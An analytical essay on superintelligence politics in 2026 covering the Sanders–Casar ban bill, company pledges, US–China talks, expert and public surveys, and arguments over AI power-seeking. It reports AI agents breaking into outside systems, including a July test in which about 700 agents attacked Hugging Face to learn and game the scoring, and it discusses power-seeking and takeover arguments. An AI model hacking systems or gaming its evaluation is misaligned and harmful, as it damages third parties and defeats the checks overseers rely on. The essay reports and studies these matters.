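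In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one part it could carry out alone.

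Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*), and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though ETV Bharat noted that he also cited Meta's delay of a model over safety concerns.

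These statements followed a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. They came from people who sell the technology, and none endorsed a ban. But they made it harder to argue that only outsiders who did not understand AI wanted a slowdown, an objection that a legislator calling for one in 2023 could expect to hear.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

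Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The bill contains a temporary pause and a permanent ban, which depend on different tests. The pause applies to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released. Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release.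 MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training at a tenth of this threshold, so it would cover DeepSeek-R1, which the bill would not. European law uses the same threshold as the bill but only adds duties above it.

The length of the pause would depend on politics as much as on safety. An administration that disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and issue weak rules, and one that liked it could take its time.

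The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, and its wording seems to have narrowed. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that, in the summary released on 3 September, superintelligence included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover AGI. According to later reports, matching people is no longer enough. The bill also covers what its sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Developers already report deception in safety tests of existing models, so this clause could restrict more than its name suggests.

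Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison or a ten-year ban from the AI industry, and courts could dissolve companies. The new department would also have to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar said some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

Some employees of AI companies supported the bill under their own names. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their endorsements carried more personal risk than a senator's, because each man was supporting a law against something his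 employer might build. Other groups worried about superintelligence were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

The bill did not advance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still there after the November elections. Bills that have not passed expire when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

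TIME published Yudkowsky's demand for a halt in 2023. It published Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* on the day the Senate received the bill, and by then a demand similar to Yudkowsky's was in draft legislation.

### Accords and summits

Trump preferred voluntary arrangements. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of its board to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it does not limit how capable a system may be.

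A few days earlier he had received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. American and Chinese officials had already held a first meeting on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and little came of it.

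Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where "SI" is the administration's term for AI. He also described the understanding more narrowly, as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A single drone strike falls under the broad version but perhaps not under the narrow one. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that neither side mentioned the understanding in any statement released after the talks, so there is no written text to show which version they agreed to.

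Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement extended that principle to more weapons, but not in writing. Both agreements concern how armed forces use AI, so a company could build superintelligence without breaking either.

Trump's language softened that autumn. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. After Shenzhen, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026), he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He ruled out any regulations that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, and Bessent insisted that the race with China continued. A president who talks about moderate regulation gives officials more room to propose it, even if he later rejects their proposals.

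### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and supporters of the ban immediately tried to put it on the new majority's agenda. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman and an original sponsor of the bill, wanted a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence to be top priorities from the first day. These are separate requests, as Landes (2026) observed in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and a Democrat could vote for a regulator but oppose the ban.

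On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*, which warned that people might not keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Common Dreams quoted two objections to it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down or asked the government to make it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and thought the real danger was the people who control AI. Her view has become less visible as company leaders issue warnings, but many critics of the industry still share it.

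On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent tests and a government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The wait was aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little human involvement. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, according to Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

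Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) collected replies to the chief executive's essay. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short to stop progress from accelerating. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked many of the proposals but said that Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. If Bullock is right, the essay is better evidence that a chief executive can now call for a slowdown than that his company will support one.

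Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, which society could relax as safety measures improved. They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. In 2023 OpenAI had suggested capping how fast capability grows each year, whereas the new proposal would cap the level of capability. The new proposal didn't specify a limit or name a body to enforce one. But OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future by building it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

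The same day, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was near a tipping point. In September he had offered Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. He now proposed a "Manchester compact" for G20 leaders to sign at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four aims, which do not include a ban: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit.

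Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was highly uncertain but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quoted him as calling it "unbelievable" how quickly AI's salience had grown since he took office in July.

Burnham's government intends to seek the international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Des Browne had recommended introducing the domestic law first. Seeking the agreement first could leave Britain without a domestic law until at least the end of 2027, and it makes the outcome depend on other countries. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support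 of the United States and China.

On 2 December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor and demanded a pause and a ban. "Call me a radical," he wrote that day, and said that human beings must keep control of the planet. He meant "radical" ironically, but most senators had not joined him. Even if the new Congress passed his bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers.

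### When "super intelligence" means AI

In September 2026 Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", saying that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Official use of the term since then shows almost nothing about whether a government accepts that superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) noted that the US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. Bostrom published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 1998, although ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) credited Trump with coining the term.

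The White House announced in September that China had agreed to use the new term too, but the official texts don't support this. In the American version the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and in the Chinese version the same body is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but this was not an agreement to adopt it. After Shenzhen, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua again wrote that Xi wanted "AI" to stay under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

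A single news report can now contain both meanings of "superintelligence." VOA's article on the Shenzhen talks used "SI" for the software that armies already have, then described Wang's essay about a machine far beyond human ability. A count of the word in government documents would show a sudden rise in late 2026, but most of it would be the new name for AI. The count would include the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though its terms are about company controls and auditors. Better evidence of how far opinion has moved is what officials propose to forbid, and at what level of capability.

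### Where each proposal stood

The table places the four kinds of proposal on Treviño's scale. The placements are the author's judgement and cover only American and British politics, because outsiders can't easily tell which ideas a Chinese official could safely support. For arrangements after superintelligence, "radical" means that few people discuss the subject outside a small literature, not that the ideas shock people.

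| Proposal | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | **Unthinkable.** People who feared superintelligence mostly worked on how to control it. | **Radical.** Yudkowsky's prediction, made in support of a halt, drew laughter at the White House. | **Radical, close to acceptable.** Hinton, Rice and Bannon signed the October statement, but neither government took it up. | **Acceptable.** Both houses of Congress have a bill and more than 70 British lawmakers want one. Both governments oppose a ban. |
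| International inspection agency | **Radical.** Musk suggested international oversight, with little support. | **Acceptable.** OpenAI proposed an agency and Guterres favoured the idea. | **Acceptable in Britain, radical in Washington.** Kratsios rejected international control at the UN. | **Acceptable.** Representative Ro Khanna wants basic inspections agreed with China, and Burnham wants independent checks. Trump still opposes global regulation. |
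| Joint project | **Radical.** Bostrom discussed international collaboration in *Superintelligence*. | **Radical.** OpenAI mentioned it briefly, and Hogarth proposed a single secure facility. | **Radical.** The congressional commission had asked for a national project instead. | **Radical.** Bessent insists that American laboratories stay ahead of China's. |
| Arrangements after superintelligence | **Radical.** Philosophers discussed Bostrom's "singleton". | **Radical.** OpenAI wanted democratic decisions but had no mechanism for them. | **Radical.** MacAskill and Moorhouse called for preparation, mainly to other specialists. | **Radical.** Altman wants society to decide how far AI may exceed people, but neither government has proposed a way to do it. |

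## Why has serious research on the subject stayed so small?

Perhaps 500 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety policy in 2025, and probably only a few dozen of them studied how to govern superintelligence across borders. Yet the median respondent to a December 2024 survey of AI researchers put the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something comparable at 10%. Some scholars may privately think the subject is important but avoid it because it sounds like science fiction. Others have examined the argument that superintelligence is dangerous and found it weak, or think global controls would be worse than the danger.

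### Counting the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates are based on the websites of organisations found with an AI search tool. In 2022 the same author had counted 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

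Some of the apparent growth in policy work must come from a longer list. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page that collects such figures second-hand, puts growth in non-technical work at 30% a year. At that rate, 100 people in 2022 would have become about 220 by 2025.

Few of the 45 policy organisations concentrate on superintelligence. The largest of the 45, with 50 people, is the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. MIRI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Forethought, where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, have a combined 33 people, some of whom are campaigners. Larger centres such as GovAI, which has 40 people, study international institutions among many other subjects. "A few dozen" is therefore a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

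Readers of the post found both overcounting and undercounting. The post counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but one reader who worked there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Another thought the total was too low because many academics do safety research without calling it that. The count also predates the political upheaval of 2026, which has probably drawn more people into the field.

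The post reports that 45 researchers on Google Scholar listed AI governance as an interest in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025, but that label covers everything from facial recognition to treaties. Publications are harder to count. *Advanced AI governance*, LawAI's literature review, includes blog posts and forum discussions as well as journal articles, but still estimates that it captures at most about 70% of the work, partly because so much of it is unpublished. The review also found more organised research describing the problem than drafting concrete proposals.

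The same wiki puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. That includes technical research, so international governance must have received much less. There is no good total for AI policy as a whole for comparison, because privacy regulators, labour economists and competition lawyers all work on AI part of the time.

### What AI researchers tell surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. The next took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 people, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those invited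 by mistake.

In the best-known question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. These figures include futures in which people survive but lose control, so they are not estimates of extinction alone.

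Small changes in wording can shift the survey's answers by decades. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, they gave 2098. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the method is, partly because her team described the 2022 round too briefly.

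In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question. Their 10% estimate matches the human median, but it is not independent support because the models probably learned from published polls.

Experts outside machine learning often expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100, and expected it around 2050 if it came at all. Someone who believes this could reasonably leave governing superintelligence to a later generation of diplomats.

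In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI, according to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that a majority wanted to slow or stop such AI. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

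In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a bad computer failure could cause that without any superintelligence.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at whether sceptical experts were unfamiliar with safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% worked on AI safety. Among other concepts, Field asked about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to survive and gain resources. Only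 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers even if it were the cause. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it and learn the term. And people can hold an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Forty-three percent were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine-learning theory.

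Field then gave each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about future technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth, a WIRED article, did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people got that far, so the survey could have missed a small effect. But if ignorance were the main obstacle, a clear explanation from a respected colleague should have changed opinions more.

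Field's respondents were also more sympathetic to concerns about catastrophic risks than the small amount of research would suggest. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, although 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

### Science fiction, careers and donors

Critics often compare superintelligence to science fiction. One of Field's respondents wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that AGI would "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Such comparisons show that critics associate the idea with films, but not that films made them reject it, since anyone who finds a prediction absurd may call it fiction.

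Academics also have more practical, career-related reasons to avoid the subject. A specialist in arms control who wants to write about superintelligence has no existing system to inspect and no treaty record to analyse. Much of the relevant literature is on web forums, and hiring committees give little weight to work published there. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, closed in 2024. The institute says the Faculty of Philosophy had barred it from raising money or hiring since 2020, but this is a single case and one side's account of a dispute.

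Philosophy journals have been more open than this case suggests. *Philosophical Studies*, one of the discipline's leading journals, has accepted several papers on whether advanced AI would be dangerous, including sceptical ones. Treaty design belongs more to international law and political science, and nobody seems to have measured how those disciplines treat people who work on superintelligence.

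A handful of donors pay for much of the field, which makes outsiders suspicious. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, describes how this money reaches politics. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research. Its fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. A scholar who values a reputation for independence might avoid a subject with so few funders.

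People may also distrust useful findings because of who supported the research. A survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most national security professionals put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in exchange for American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the petition for a ban, supported the survey. That support gives sceptical officials an easy reason to ignore the result, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

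### Would a powerful AI try to take over?

Many warnings about superintelligence rest on the argument that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems whose goals differ from ours will seek it at our expense. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this argument moves too quickly from the claim that power would be useful to the claim that many agents would pursue it, and then to the claim that they would pursue it until humanity permanently lost control. Only the last claim implies a catastrophe. He points out that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

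Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing in 2021. They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. V\* is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. So a state has high power if an agent with unknown goals could expect to do well from there.

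Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more possible futures has at least as much power as one with fewer under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Shutdown has only one possible future. A patient agent that values being shut down at 3 and four other states at 2, 2, 1 and 1 will let people switch it off. Swapping the 3 with any of the other values makes the agent prefer to keep running.

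Thorstad replies that nobody makes an AI by shuffling its values. He would value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. These numbers could in principle be swapped, but that doesn't make him likely to rob her, and training should likewise make some values far more probable than others. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then choose Dreamland. So either the danger has an easy fix, or counting options is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

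In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replied to an earlier version of this critique. Using a more general model, he found that power-seeking is a real tendency but is often little help in predicting what an agent will do, because many choices can't be ranked by power until one knows what the agent wants. The tendency predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it most wants, whatever that is. Superintelligence, as campaigners imagine it, would be such an agent. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument, since reliably aligning AI may not be hard.

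The break-in of July 2026 weakens one part of Thorstad's case. He had asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused on moral grounds, which he took as evidence that language models understand which means are unacceptable. In the break-in, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that the agents did so mainly to learn how the test was scored and to game it. A model's answer to a moral question is evidently weak evidence of how agents will behave when given a target. The attack supports the claim that AI systems will sometimes pursue useful means at other people's expense. It is much weaker evidence that they would seek control of humanity,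 which is the claim Thorstad most disputes.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They accept that AI could change the world as much as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt the buildings and reorganised the work around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hospitals and banks will likewise adopt AI only as fast as they can make it reliable and change their procedures.

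Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a very capable system can do only what people give it access to, so audits, monitoring and restricted permissions can keep it in check even if its goals are imperfect. They doubt that AI could far outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting, where the world is hard to predict. They oppose policies that limit who may build advanced AI, because these concentrate the technology in a few hands and fail badly once somebody evades them. They prefer resilience, meaning defences that work no matter who builds what. On this view, a treaty on superintelligence would make the world less safe, so it makes sense that few people are designing one.

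Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied that people have adopted AI much faster than earlier technologies, often before their employers approved it. The comparison with electricity is also incomplete, because an AI company can use a new model for AI research as soon as it exists, without waiting for hospitals or factories to change.

The events of 2026 bear on this disagreement more than on any other. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents that negotiate contracts and models that help answer mathematical questions open for decades. In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers thought AI could already speed up its own development with little human involvement, though this is opinion rather than measurement. Rapid adoption counts against a forecast of slow change. The July attack is more ambiguous, because nothing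 about it rules out Narayanan and Kapoor's possible reply that it was a security failure with ordinary remedies, such as better isolation and closer monitoring.

### Attention that belongs elsewhere

Some critics worry that politicians neglect other issues while they discuss superintelligence. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that officials have limited time and political capital. He pointed to Sam Altman's testimony to Congress that year. Altman proposed licences for future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, which affected OpenAI's business at the time. O'Shaughnessy also warned that treating AI as a security matter moves decisions into closed forums such as the G7, where civil rights groups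 and poorer countries have little say.

Loi and colleagues go further and object to the reasoning itself. By that reasoning, even a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out countless future generations outweighs any harm to people today, such as discrimination or lost privacy. But the 1% comes from experts' guesses about something that has never happened. They also complain that companies present superintelligence as inevitable, so the public can discuss how to align it but not whether anyone should build it.

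This objection is strong against an executive who talks about distant dangers to avoid rules on current products, but weaker against people campaigning to ban superintelligence. These campaigners deny that superintelligence is inevitable, and they want the public to decide whether anyone builds it. They also don't need to count future generations, because a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is an expected loss of about 80 million lives. The 1% is a guess, as is any claim that the probability is zero.

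Loi and colleagues also wrote that a focus on existential risk suits companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. That was easier to believe in 2025, before the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt the training of the largest models. O'Shaughnessy's 2023 suggestion that progress might soon need new breakthroughs has also dated, as AI has since advanced to solving research problems in mathematics. His point that political attention is limited doesn't depend on that forecast. Researchers have run experiments to test whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms.

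### Fear of the remedy

Some people accept that the stakes are enormous but still don't want global controls, because if an authority able to enforce them everywhere became tyrannical, no outside power would be left to oppose it. The economist Bryan Caplan made the general argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), writing that totalitarian states have fallen partly because they could be compared with freer and richer neighbours, which a world government would not have. He put the chance of a worldwide totalitarian regime lasting a thousand years at 5%. This figure, like the estimates of extinction, is a personal judgement.

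Supporters of a treaty reply that its scope can be narrow. Inspectors who look for large clusters of specialised chips don't need to read anyone's messages, and governments already accept inspections of nuclear material. This argument weakens as better algorithms let developers train on fewer chips, because inspectors would have to search many more places. Nothing in 2026 reduces this worry, and a more capable AI would also be a better tool for surveillance.

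Others fear losing what superintelligence could provide. About 60 million people die each year, and a machine that could cure most diseases would save many of them, so a twenty-year halt might lead to more deaths than any war. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered a version of this argument and concluded that, for a utilitarian who counts all future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today needn't accept this conclusion, because most of them would die during a long delay.

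Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that haste would destroy the benefits too. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built smarter minds, but they think that building them now would kill everyone. Their reply works if disaster is nearly certain, but if the risk were 10%, an eighty-year-old might reasonably accept it while a parent of young children might not.

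### Disagreement or stigma?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and paired the optimistic ones with the pessimistic ones. In 82% of pairs, one person could not consistently hold both views. The speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, agree that extinction would be unacceptable but differ over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. The method covers only what people say in public.

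An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in 2024, had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences over eight weeks. At the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Embarrassment can't easily explain a gap that remained after weeks of discussion among people whose task was to find out why they disagreed.

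The best evidence of stigma comes from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). If his account is accurate, this is preference falsification, but it is only one man's account. Other researchers soon spoke up too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. But Christiano had published a 22% estimate of the probability of an AI takeover in 2023, so he was not revealing a hidden belief.

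Disagreement on the merits therefore probably explains more of the neglect than stigma does. Sceptics have detailed reasons for their views and tend to hold on to them after reading the other side's case. But disagreement can't explain all of the neglect, because a median estimate of 10% would seem to justify more than a few dozen researchers. Scarce funding and poor career prospects may explain much of the rest, and neither depends on stigma. Stigma looks more important among company employees and executives, who have had more to lose by speaking than anonymous survey respondents.

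This judgement rests largely on evidence from computer scientists, who would not design a treaty. An anonymous survey of international lawyers, political scientists and arms-control specialists could test it. Respondents would say how important they think the subject is, whether they would publish on it under their own names, and how many of their colleagues they think consider it important. If stigma is the main cause, many would rate the subject as important but be unwilling to publish on it, and would underestimate their colleagues' interest. If they mostly reject the case for the subject on its merits, they would rate it as unimportant even anonymously.

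## When does public worry become political pressure?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about a third see a high risk that it will wipe out humanity. But when Gallup asked Americans in September 2026 to name the country's most important problem, about 1% mentioned computers or technology. Concern about AI is common but has low salience, meaning that people give it little weight compared with other issues. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that doesn't change anyone's vote. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters approved almost every local measure to restrict data centres, though mostly for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

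### What Americans tell pollsters

On 8 October 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll on the speed of AI development. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% of adults answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

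About eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said this about protecting workers, and about half said it about promoting innovation. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up for another.

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk that AI would hack into secure computer systems, 65% that it would destroy large numbers of jobs, and 33% that it would lead to human extinction. The Czech news site iDNES.cz, apparently describing the same poll, reports that 57% thought AI was bad for society. Most Republicans and most Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

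We can't infer which policy people want from their concern about extinction. The Future of Life Institute asked about policy directly in a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. Support for a permanent ban is lower than 64%, because that figure includes people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe and controllable.

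The institute also runs the petition for a ban, so it had an interest in the result. ControlAI had a similar interest when it paid YouGov to survey 2,344 British adults in January 2025. Sixty percent supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. YouGov is an established pollster, but a sponsor can choose the questions and decide which results to publicise. The results would be more convincing if a pollster with no position on the ban repeated both surveys and also asked about the drawbacks of a ban.

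### Polls outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The median across the countries was 34%, and South Korea's figure was 16%.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the population. People may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Someone who likes AI products could still want a limit on superintelligence, so the survey is poor evidence of what the Chinese public would think of a treaty.

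AI appears to be a low priority for the public worldwide. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in 107 countries that asked people to name their country's most important problem. A median of 23% named the economy, and the next most common answers were work, politics and safety.

### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters get very different results depending on how they ask whether AI matters. Each month, Gallup (2026) asks roughly 1,200 adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list, and people can give more than one answer. For *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center instead gave registered voters a list of 16 issues and asked how important each was to their vote. AI was very important to 44% of them,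 compared with 84% for the economy.

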